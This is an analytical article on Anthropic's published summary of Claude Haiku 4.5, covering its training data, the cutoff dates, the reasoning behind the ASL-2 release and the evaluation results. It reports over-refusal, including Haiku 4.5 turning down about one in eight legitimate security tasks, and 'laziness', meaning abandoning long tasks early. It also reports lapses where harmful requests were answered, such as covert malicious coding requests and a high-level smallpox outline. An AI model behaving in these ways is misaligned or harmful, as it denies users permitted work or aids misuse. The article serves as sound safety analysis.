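# Anthropic's Transparency Hub Summary of Claude Haiku 4.5

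## What is the summary, and what does it say about the model?

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to write prose and computer code. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released it on 15 October 2025. Haiku is the small, fast and cheap class of Claude model; Sonnet and Opus are larger. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Anthropic priced the model at $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). It claimed coding performance similar to that of Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. It also suggested having the larger Sonnet 4.5 plan a job and a team of Haiku 4.5 copies do the parts in parallel.

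The model answers quickly by default. Users can switch on "extended thinking" to have it reason in writing before it answers, and they can read that reasoning. The previous small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, had no such mode. These details come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a long document that covers the model's training, safety tests and release decision. Anthropic warns there that it is uncertain how closely the written reasoning matches the model's real reasoning.

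The summary is a table of twelve fields, much shorter than the 39-page card. The last field contains a few paragraphs of safety highlights on misuse, behaviour in staged scenarios and dangerous capabilities. The summary is one entry in Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026), which is part of the Transparency Hub site.

Both documents rely on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's policy for matching a model's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities found in testing. At the time, the policy grouped security measures and deployment limits into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 and two larger models from the same period, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, under the stricter ASL-3.

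### The Transparency Hub

Anthropic opened the Hub on 27 February 2025, about eight months before it released Haiku 4.5. In the launch post, Anthropic (2025) said that developers of advanced AI owe the public a clear view of how they manage risk while regulation is still taking shape. It also gave the practical reason that companies like Anthropic had signed up to a growing number of transparency schemes, each with its own documentation requirements, and the Hub would address them all in a "unified framework".

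The Transparency Hub has three parts. The Model Report holds the model summaries. A second part, now called System Trust and Reporting, covers how Anthropic polices users. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), as this part was first titled, reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026.

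The third part, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* (2024), shows most clearly how the single framework works. Its text is a few months older than the Hub. It lists eight sets of promises the company has made, including the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, the safety commitments of the AI Seoul Summit and an accord on elections. Because Anthropic finds that their core requirements overlap considerably, it describes each practice once and tags the description with the commitments it serves. The paragraph on the RSP, for instance, carries tags for the Hiroshima code, the Seoul safety commitments and a separate Seoul business pledge.

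Anthropic soon used the Hub in its reporting to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that collects companies' reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code. The OECD published Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on 15 April 2025. Most of the report's answers are a single sentence directing the reader to a named section of the Hub. Anthropic answered the question about the sources of its training data only by referring readers to the Model Report.

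The short fields of a model summary therefore matter more than their length suggests, since they also serve as Anthropic's answer to a government-backed questionnaire. That answer changes whenever the page does. Anthropic filed it when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the model in question, but the same reference now leads to a page that opens with models from autumn 2026. The Hub also holds mandatory reporting. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, the company posts the completed templates required by the European law there.

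### What the fields contain

Several of the summary's twelve fields are little more than links. They link to the launch announcement for benchmark scores, the Usage Policy for permitted uses, and the developer documentation for advice on building software with the model. The card also refers to the announcement for benchmarks, so neither document includes the general capability scores.

The summary also lists the model's modalities, the kinds of material it takes in and puts out. It gives text (including voice dictation) and images as input, and text, diagrams and "audio via text-to-speech" as output. But *Claude Haiku 4.5*, the model's page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists only text and images as input and only text as output. The voice features therefore probably belong to Anthropic's apps, which turn the user's speech into text for the model and the model's text into speech.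 The Hub's entries for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 describe their modalities in the same way as its Haiku 4.5 entry, which fits this explanation.

Under hardware and software, Anthropic lists cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform, and the programming tools PyTorch, JAX and Triton, which are used to build and run neural networks. It does not say how many chips it used, what kind they were or how long it used them. Anthropic uses the same sentence to describe the hardware and software for much larger models, so it reveals almost nothing specific to Haiku 4.5.

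The summary describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learned language from a large and varied body of data. In post-training, Anthropic adjusted it to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", using methods that included reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. People or another AI model judges the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

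The data came from five sources:

- publicly available information on the internet
- non-public data from third parties
- data from labelling services and paid contractors
- data from Claude users who had opted in to its use for training
- data that Anthropic generated internally

Neither the summary nor the card gives each source's share of the data, so readers can't tell whether user conversations, for example, made up a tenth of it or a thousandth.

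The summary's passages on training are nearly an abridgement of the card, with some sentences almost word for word the same. Overall, the summary cuts more than it adds, but the modalities, the list of places where customers can get the model and the hardware field have no counterpart in the card's description of the model.

The summary omits some details about where the data came from. In the system card, Anthropic says that its web crawler, which collects public pages, follows industry practice on "robots.txt", the file that states whether crawlers may copy a site. The crawler does not enter pages behind a password, login or CAPTCHA, and site owners can identify its visits. Anthropic also says that it removed duplicates from the data and filtered it with classifiers. These omissions hardly matter to most readers, but a publisher who wants to know whether Anthropic respected its wishes will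 find the answer only in the card. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem in its Hiroshima report, since it cited a system card alongside the Model Report when discussing copyright.

The summary also omits that Anthropic trained the model to keep track of how much of its context window it has used. The context window is the most text a model can process at once, which for Haiku 4.5 is 200,000 tokens. According to the card, the model learns to wrap up when the limit is near and to keep working when it is not. Together with other measures, this reduced what Anthropic calls "laziness", where a model abandons a long task early or cuts corners. Developers who run the model on long jobs would want to know about this training.

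The summary also mentions paid contractors but omits the card's paragraph about them, in which Anthropic promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices. This omission loses less information, because the paragraph states a policy without giving pay rates or audit results.

### Two dates for the training data

The most awkward problem in the descriptive fields is the date February 2025, which the summary gives both as the model's knowledge cutoff and as the date of the public internet data it trained on. The card gives the same date for the internet data, and the trade publication InfoQ (2025) repeated it in its report on the release.

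Anthropic's developer documentation conflicts with the Transparency Hub's entry for Haiku 4.5. By 27 October 2025, twelve days after the release, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* listed a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025 for the model. A footnote defines the first as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the second as the broader date range of the data used in training. The two can differ because the most recent months may be thinly covered when a company gathers its data. The footnote directs readers to the Transparency Hub for more information.

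The model's own documentation page still gave the July date at the end of August 2026, so the date was not a momentary error. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, also describes the model as trained on data up to July 2025, and Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *Claude Haiku 4.5* (2025), gives July too.

The footnote in the documentation illustrates the training data cutoff with Sonnet 4.5, "trained on publicly available information through July 2025", so the term covers public information, at least for that model. This makes it hard to believe that the dates differ because the web data stopped in February and the other four sources ran on to July.

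The neighbouring entries on the Hub are a better clue. The table lists their dates next to the training cutoffs from Anthropic's developer documentation (first three rows) or help page (last two).

| Model | Hub: knowledge cutoff | Hub: public internet data | Training cutoff elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | January 2025 | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
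| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | May 2025 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | May 2025 | May 2025 | August 2025 |

Through September 2025, the Hub gave separate dates for reliable knowledge and internet data, and the internet-data date matched the documentation. For Haiku 4.5 and the next three models, it gave a single date for both. A typo would not normally recur across four models. Anthropic may have changed its convention, or someone may have begun filling both fields with the reliable-knowledge date, but these are guesses. Anthropic has posted no correction on the Hub or in the documentation, and the conflict is unexplained.

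July is probably the better answer, because the documentation distinguishes the two dates and defines each. The number of sources for each date is weak evidence, since the summary and the card share their wording, InfoQ was repeating Anthropic, and Microsoft presumably got its date from Anthropic too. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to test the model on exam questions published in May 2025 and needs to be sure that it did not see them in training. The questions are safe to use if the summary's date is right, but they may not be if the documentation's is.

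### Where customers can get the model

The summary lists four ways to use Haiku 4.5: Claude.ai, Anthropic's API, and the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. It leaves out Microsoft's cloud, although the model is in Microsoft's catalogue.

The list was right about the cloud services on release day but is now out of date. On 18 November 2025, about five weeks after the release, Microsoft announced that Haiku 4.5 was available in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, as LatestLY's *Microsoft Brings Claude Models to Foundry* (2025) reported. Anthropic described this offering as a public preview. Full commercial release came later, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Haiku 4.5 as one of the first two models included. The Hub first listed Microsoft in its entry for Opus 4.5, also from November 2025.

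Anthropic never went back to add it for Haiku 4.5, though it does revise old entries. The one for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 now has a notice under access that both models are retired. The Haiku 4.5 summary may therefore have changed since release day, and may still be out of date. It also doesn't say how long the model will remain available. In its developer documentation, Anthropic promises not to retire the model before 15 October 2026, and Google Cloud promises not to retire it from its own service before 7 December 2026.

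Newer entries avoid these errors by leaving the information out. The entry for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is the last with fields for access surfaces, knowledge cutoff and hardware. All five entries from September and October 2026 lack them, including the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct successor to Haiku 4.5. These entries still describe the training data in general terms, and now mention that duplicates were removed, which Haiku 4.5's summary omits, but they don't give a date for the data or list the cloud platforms that offer the model.

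## Why was Haiku 4.5 released under the lower safety standard?

The summary's table states that Anthropic deployed Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, a standard that determined how strong the company's protections against misuse and theft of the model had to be. The policy in force at the time was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. It made ASL-2 the minimum for every Anthropic model and required ASL-3 if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, or if Anthropic could not show that it was safely below that level.

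### What the two standards required

Each standard has deployment measures, which cover how people use the model, and security measures, which cover theft of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

For deployment, ASL-2 requires Anthropic to publish a model card, enforce its usage policy, train the model to refuse harmful requests and run automated checks for misuse. Anthropic must also filter the data customers use to train the model further, and pay people who find "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat a model's refusals generally. For security, ASL-2 requires a system that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers, with measures such as supplier reviews, office access controls and limits on copying the model's weights.

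ASL-3 is much more demanding. Anthropic has to show that its protections hold up against people who persistently try to misuse the dangerous capability. It needs several layers of defence, deliberate attacks by testers, constant monitoring and quick fixes for any jailbreak. In practice, the layers include classifiers that screen both users' messages and the model's answers, according to the news report *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to protect the weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insider threats and untargeted hacking by states, though not against a state that singles out Anthropic. Anthropic estimates in its policy that this takes 5–10% of its staff. It first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

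Two capability thresholds could move a model up to ASL-3. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. This help is measured against what those people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. Crossing this threshold triggers both halves of ASL-3.

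A model crosses the other threshold, for AI research, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it triggers only the security half, plus a requirement for a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are under control. Anthropic accepts an easier check in place of the full test. If a model can't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic concludes that it hasn't crossed the threshold. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, only ongoing assessment.

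In a full assessment, Anthropic needs strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills, including evidence from versions without safety training, and it must allow for tools that a realistic attacker could add. If it can't show this, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

This is why the summary refers to ruling out ASL-3. The Sonnet 4.5 system card explains that a low score on a "rule-out" test shows that a model lacks a capability, while a high score means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out.

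The policy exempts a model from the full assessment if it is not "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. To count as notably more capable, a model needs a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 did not meet this bar, so the smaller Haiku 4.5 presumably didn't either, although Anthropic doesn't make this argument in Haiku 4.5's card. The exemption may explain why the testing was light, but it can't justify ASL-2 by itself, because Anthropic's strongest models already had ASL-3 and the company still had to decide which standard a weaker one needed.

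### The argument and its numbers

Anthropic (2026) says it released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 because of its test results. The model belongs to a smaller class, so the company tested it to confirm that it did not need ASL-3. The tests covered biology, autonomy (software engineering and AI research) and cybersecurity. In most categories Haiku 4.5 scored below Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. In one evaluation it scored "slightly above" Sonnet 4 but "clearly below" the models under ASL-3. On one task of another evaluation it scored slightly above other models but "far below the threshold of concern".

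The summary gives no scores for any of this. The ones below come from the system cards for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Models under ASL-3 | Anthropic's threshold for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology Task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Opus 4.1: 0.85; Sonnet 4.5: 0.89 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
| Long-Form Virology Task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 | Opus 4: 0.75; Sonnet 4.5: 0.88 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
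| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 | Opus 4.1: 0.43; Sonnet 4.5: 0.40 | 0.22, the average expert score |
| Synthesis screening, criterion 4 | 0.50 | Not given | Sonnet 4.5: 0.42 | No figure for this criterion |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | 36.6% | 36.7% | Opus 4.1: 43.8%; Sonnet 4.5: 45.3% | 50% |
| Cybench, 32 challenges | 15 | 22 | Not given | None |

The long-form virology tasks test whether an AI agent can carry out long, error-prone work related to acquiring a dangerous virus. The troubleshooting test consists of specialist virology questions with images. The synthesis-screening test measures whether a model could get around the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from open-source software, and its hard subset contains those that would take an engineer more than an hour. Cybench is a set of professional-level hacking puzzles,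 and a model gets credit for solving a puzzle at least once in 30 attempts.

The word "slightly" understates Haiku 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4 on Virology Task 1. The lead was 16 points, larger than the gaps by which Haiku 4.5 trailed Opus 4.1 (9 points) and Sonnet 4.5 (13 points), yet the summary calls the gap to Opus 4.1 clear. Haiku 4.5's score of 0.76 also falls in the middle zone where Anthropic's own rule calls for additional evaluation, much nearer the top than the bottom.

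Anthropic discusses this result in Haiku 4.5's card. The lead came mainly from one of the task's two parts. On the same part of Task 2, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.19 to Sonnet 4's 0.69, so Anthropic concluded that the model's ability on that part was not robust. The total for each task roughly equals its two part scores multiplied together, which is why Haiku 4.5 got only 0.17 overall on Task 2 despite scoring 0.87 on the other part. This scoring seems reasonable because an attacker needs every stage to work. Task 2 is the best biological evidence for ASL-2, and the only biology result in the table that falls below a stated rule-out threshold.

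A low score can have other causes, though. Opus 4.1 also did poorly on Task 2, and Anthropic attributed this to not having used a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions of Haiku 4.5, but it doesn't say whether the reported scores came from one of them. It also doesn't explain why Haiku 4.5 did so much worse on Task 2 than on Task 1.

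"Slightly" is fairer for the synthesis-screening test, where Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42. But "far below the threshold of concern" is stronger than anything in the card. Anthropic wrote there that the model was far from a perfect score and did not reliably pass, which does not show that it was far from dangerous. Sonnet 4 had reached or nearly reached the top score on the test's other four criteria, so this criterion was the only one with much room to distinguish between models. Haiku 4.5 scored higher on it than any earlier model.

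Haiku 4.5's other biology results are closer to Sonnet 4's than Anthropic's wording suggests. Anthropic counts three of the five evaluations as "clearly below" Sonnet 4. One of the three is LAB-Bench, a set of questions about ordinary laboratory research. Haiku 4.5 scored two to five points lower than Sonnet 4 on three of the four LAB-Bench tasks and nine points higher on the fourth, reading figures. The averages are nearly equal, at 0.57 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.58 for Sonnet 4.

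On the troubleshooting test, Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4 but beat the experts' average of 22.1%. Sonnet 4.5's card states that the test is "no longer valid as a rule-out" because all the models in its comparison had passed that average. Haiku 4.5's card does not mention this, since Anthropic refers readers to the Sonnet 4.5 card for the thresholds.

The card's claim that Haiku 4.5 "remained well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern" is hard to accept as written. The model scored above the threshold on the troubleshooting test and close to the rule-in score on Virology Task 1. Anthropic may mean the policy's broader capability threshold, which isn't determined by any single test. If so, the claim is a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and it depends heavily on the model's resemblance to Sonnet 4.

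The case for the lower standard is stronger outside biology. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 practically tied on the hard SWE-bench problems, although Haiku 4.5 was tested on 45 and Sonnet 4 on 42. Both scored well below the 50% threshold. Anthropic did not treat that threshold as decisive. It wrote in Sonnet 4.5's card that its models were "arguably" already at the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, although Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.3%, which was closer to the threshold than Haiku 4.5's score. Haiku 4.5 clearly lagged on Cybench, but Anthropic ran only a subset of its cyber tests and had no formal threshold to compare the result with.

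Anthropic also ran some harder biology tests, which it normally uses to rule out ASL-4, the standard above ASL-3. It reports that Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them, but gives no figures.

### What the summary leaves out about the testing

The summary omits that all of these tests were automated. According to the card, Anthropic did not run human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, or have experts probe the model for dangerous biological knowledge. It chose tests that gave "rapid, reproducible results" and gave low priority to those on which models already scored near the maximum.

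Automated tests have known limits. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most publicly described multiple-choice biorisk tests saturated quickly, and that AI systems now clearly outperform human experts on them. A test that nearly every model passes can't be used to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic also acknowledges in Sonnet 4.5's card that it is not sure how help measured on a test translates into help in the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

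The lack of human trials matters more because the argument relies on Sonnet 4, whose assessment included them. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists a trial on acquiring biological weapons as well as expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. *Primers • Claude 4* gives the trial results as multiples of how well people did without the model: 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, with a limit of 2.8. Anthropic considered Opus 4 too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 has no such figure, so its case relies on Sonnet 4's and assumes that models with similar automated scores would give people similar help.

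Anthropic also skipped government testing of Haiku 4.5 before release because the model "is not considered a frontier model", though it had given government partners early access to previous models, including Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't seem to have broken a promise. The August 2025 version of its commitments (Anthropic, 2025) names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as past evaluators, under a list of techniques that Anthropic "may employ".

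Anthropic reports biological weapons results for Haiku 4.5 but no chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, even though that part of the card is headed "CBRN evaluations". This was its usual practice. It ran no chemical tests of its own for Sonnet 4.5, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency whose results it doesn't publish. But in the launch announcement, Anthropic claimed that its testing showed "only limited risks" for all four kinds of weapon, and gave this as the reason for ASL-2. In the summary, it is more careful and claims only to have tested biology.

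The summary omits a detail that counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic tested several snapshots, or versions saved during development, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests instead of the released version, which it says did not differ significantly. This helps avoid understating what the model can do, but a different snapshot could have done better on an individual test. The method Anthropic described for Sonnet 4.5 was more thorough because it collected the scores achieved by any snapshot.

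### Is "not a frontier model" a good enough reason?

There is a sensible case for testing a small model less, because human trials are slow and expensive, and a company with limited staff should run them where it is most likely to find something new. Customers had also been using Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 for five months, so releasing Haiku 4.5 under the same standard would probably add little risk if it was no more dangerous. The poor results on Virology Task 2 and Cybench support that view.

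However, "frontier" describes how a model compares with the best models of its day, while the CBRN threshold compares it with what people could do in 2023. Because the threshold is fixed, a model can be well behind Anthropic's larger models and still cross it. Little can be concluded from the label, since Anthropic's own launch announcement offered Haiku 4.5 to customers who wanted "near-frontier performance".

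Comparing the model with a single predecessor has problems too. Haiku 4.5 was much better than Sonnet 4 at one virology task and much worse at the other, so the verdict depends on how Anthropic weighted the two tasks, which it doesn't explain. Small increases in capability can also add up over repeated comparisons if each new model is judged only against the last approved one. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in Sonnet 4.5's card, though about a different biology test. This is a small worry for Haiku 4.5, which is only one comparison away from a model that was assessed more thoroughly, but it would be a bigger one if Anthropic used Haiku 4.5 as the benchmark for the next small model.

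Sonnet 4.5 also had no human uplift trials or outside expert red-teaming, but this lighter evidence supports the decision about its safety standard better than the one about Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5 similar to or better than models under ASL-3 and released it under ASL-3, so a mistake in that comparison would have meant unnecessary protection. It found Haiku 4.5 similar to a model under ASL-2 and released it under ASL-2, so a mistake would have meant too little protection.

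### "More capable", or impossible to rule out?

According to the summary, Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 the stricter standard, ASL-3, because they "are more capable". But in the Sonnet 4.5 entry, directly below on the Hub, Anthropic writes that it has not determined whether that model definitely passed the threshold. It applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out the risk that the model could help with weapons. Someone who read only the summary could easily think Anthropic had found both models capable of such help.

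The two statements are compatible, because greater capability makes a risk harder to rule out. But the summary doesn't explain that Anthropic can apply ASL-3 simply because it is unsure about a danger, while to apply ASL-2 it must say it has ruled the danger out. The lower standard therefore requires a stronger claim, which Anthropic made for Haiku 4.5 with less evidence than it had for Sonnet 4.

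### Haiku 5.5 and the rewritten policy

Anthropic replaced this framework about four months after the release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026, centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review, and moves its notes on ASLs to an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the same structure. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, one lesson behind the rewrite was that it is still difficult to determine when a model has crossed a threshold. Haiku 4.5's virology scores illustrate this difficulty.

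The Hub's newest entries use different capability thresholds. CB-1 applies when a model could give people with only basic technical training substantial help in producing chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. It is close to the old CBRN threshold but leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. CB-2, a higher threshold, covers help with developing new weapons, which takes rare expertise. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for a set of protections, and says it deployed Claude Opus 5.5 with them because it treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities.

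Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. It treats the model as meeting CB-1, the weapons threshold, and gives it the same chemical and biological safeguards as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, including filters that detect and block requests for help with such weapons. Anthropic again ran only automated tests because the model was "not at the frontier". On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. Anthropic said in Sonnet 5's June 2026 system card that Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier either. Being behind the frontier did not keep Haiku 5.5 below the weapons threshold, but it still brings lighter testing and somewhat lighter safeguards. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards that also limit access to biology research capabilities with harmful uses.

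Anthropic also used comparison to rule out CB-2 for Haiku 5.5. It estimated that the model was less capable in this area than Opus 5 and well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, none of which meet the threshold. This inference is safer than the one from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 because three of the reference models are well ahead of Haiku 5.5, while Sonnet 4 was roughly level with Haiku 4.5. There was one exception, as there had been on Virology Task 1 a year earlier, when Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one biology test. But it struggled to use what it got right there, and struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks, which Anthropic says limits how far it could replace human experts.

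## How well did the model resist misuse?

Under ASL-2, Anthropic had to train Haiku 4.5 to refuse harmful requests. The summary's first safety highlight covers requests for malicious code, such as malware and hacking tools. The model refused 100% of these in a basic test. In a second test, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, it refused 69.4% without added protections and 99.2% with them. With the protections on, it also helped with 87.7% of legitimate security tasks.

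### Harmful coding requests

Readers can learn very little from the 100% score. For the basic test, Anthropic gives a model ordinary coding tools and 150 malicious requests, according to the Sonnet 4.5 card. Sonnet 4.5 failed on only two of them. Haiku 3.5 also scored 100%, so the test could only show whether Haiku 4.5 did worse than the previous small model. Anthropic reports Haiku 3.5's score in Haiku 4.5's card but not in the summary.

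The Claude Code test is harder, and Anthropic had just rebuilt it. It has 49 malicious prompts on topics such as malware, attacks that knock websites offline and software for spying on people. Another 61 prompts are either harmless or "dual-use", meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. They include requests to scan a network and test a website for weaknesses. A good model refuses the malicious prompts and helps with the rest.

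Anthropic ran the test without mitigations (protections added around a model), with Claude Code's existing mitigations, and with revised mitigations it prepared for the release.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: none / earlier / revised mitigations | Permitted requests assisted: none / earlier / revised mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% / 96.3% / 99.2% | 88.9% / 81.5% / 87.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% / 96.7% / 95.5% | 97.5% / 92.8% / 100% |
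| Haiku 3.5 | 70.0% / 77.1% / 79.9% | 82.0% / 59.3% / 66.6% |

The model refused 69.4% of the 49 harmful requests, so it failed to refuse about 15. With the revised mitigations, that number averaged less than one. (Some scores don't match a whole number of prompts, so Anthropic evidently ran each prompt several times.) The model assisted with 87.7% of the 61 permitted requests, so it wrongly refused seven or eight.

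Anthropic compares Haiku 4.5's refusals with those of Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but gives no comparison for the 87.7%. Under the same mitigations, Sonnet 4.5 helped with every permitted request, though it was looser with harmful ones, letting through about two of the 49. Haiku 4.5 would turn down about one in eight of a security professional's legitimate requests if their work resembled the test. Anthropic presents the 87.7% as evidence that Haiku 4.5 "can be helpful without compromising safety". That is fair compared with Haiku 3.5, but Sonnet 4.5, the larger model, gave up far less helpfulness.

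Haiku 4.5 refused all the harmful requests in one test but only two-thirds in another, even though the summary describes both sets as "clearly harmful". The older version of the Claude Code test offers a likely explanation. It included both overt requests, such as one for a program that encrypts files and demands payment, and covert ones, where an innocent-looking request involved a malicious file. Anthropic reported in Sonnet 4.5's card that, without mitigations, the model refused 95.6% of the overt requests but only 52.4% of the covert ones. If the 49 new prompts include covert requests, those would lower Haiku 4.5's score, but Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown.

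The mitigations are two pieces of text. One is a passage in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Anthropic says the passage helps the model identify defensive work and tells it not to improve malicious code. The other is a reminder, attached to the file-reading tool's results, to check whether a file is malicious. The earlier wording made Haiku 4.5 refuse too many permitted requests, so Anthropic changed the system prompt again before release, which improved both scores.

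A few instructions therefore raised refusals by 30 points and lowered helpfulness by about one point. This suggests that Haiku 4.5 could usually recognise a harmful request once it had been told to look for one. But Anthropic revised the instructions based on the results of this test, then reported scores on the same test. It doesn't mention checking the new wording on fresh prompts, so 99.2% may be somewhat too high.

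### Developers who use the API

The mitigations are part of Claude Code, not the model. A company that builds its own coding assistant on Anthropic's API, which lets developers connect Claude to their own software, gets neither Claude Code's system prompt nor its file-reading tool. For that company, 69.4% is the better starting estimate. Readers can easily miss this because the summary mentions "safety protections" and "enhanced safety measures" without explaining them.

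The developer can write similar instructions with almost no effort, and should then test them on permitted requests as well as harmful ones, because Anthropic's earlier wording made the model less useful.

Instructions don't protect against a developer who wants the malware, because that developer can leave them out. Anthropic then has to rely on the model's training and on its own efforts to catch misuse. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic says it monitors extensively for malicious coding and takes action against accounts, but the refusal rates don't measure how well this works.

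### Retests of harmful tasks in 2026

Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 again in October 2026 as a comparison for Haiku 5.5. This time Anthropic ran 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones ten times each, with no added mitigations. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the malicious requests and assisted with 88.7% of the permitted ones, compared with 84.3% and 98.9% for Haiku 5.5.

Haiku 4.5's refusal score was about three points lower than in 2025, but this is poor evidence that the model had become less safe. The set of malicious prompts had grown from 49 to 61, and if the new prompts were harder, they could account for the whole difference. The comparison between the two Haiku models is sounder because it uses the same test for both. Anthropic gave no new score for Haiku 4.5 with mitigations, so no later result supports or contradicts the 99.2% in the summary.

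The retest also included a computer-use test that was missing from the original card. Anthropic gave the models control of a computer in a closed test environment and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Haiku 4.5 refused 66 of them (58.9%), while Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%.

Haiku 4.5 was probably behind its larger contemporaries here too. In the Hub's November 2025 entry for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a test covering the same three areas, in which Opus 4.5 refused 88.4% of requests and Opus 4.1 refused 67.0%. Both percentages match a whole number of refusals out of 112, so this may well be the same set of tasks. Anthropic had promoted Haiku 4.5 as particularly good at using computers, so this is a notable gap in the original testing.

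### Harmful requests in conversation

Haiku 4.5 did much better in ordinary conversation, although the summary omits these results. Anthropic first tested the models on single requests that broke its usage policy. Haiku 4.5 gave a harmless response 99.38% of the time, compared with 99.29% for Sonnet 4.5, 98.76% for Opus 4.1 and 99.72% for Haiku 3.5. The difference between the two Haiku models was not statistically significant.

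The larger improvement was in over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request. Haiku 4.5 refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 4.26% for Haiku 3.5. For example, Haiku 3.5 refused to explain the warning signs of radicalisation to parents, while Haiku 4.5 answered the question.

Haiku 4.5's lapses were mostly on scientific topics, including biological and radiological weapons. It occasionally gave high-level information, apparently assuming that the user had an academic purpose. When asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, it gave long warnings and then a theoretical outline, whereas Haiku 3.5 had refused. Anthropic judged that the answer was not nearly detailed enough to cause harm, but said it was working on more consistent refusals. The lapses were rare, but they were in the area that mattered most to the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

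In November 2025, Anthropic repeated the single-request tests in six languages for the Opus 4.5 card. Haiku 4.5 gave harmless responses 99.31% of the time and refused 0.10% of harmless requests. Its lowest harmless rate was 99.10%, in Korean, so translating a request did little to weaken its refusals.

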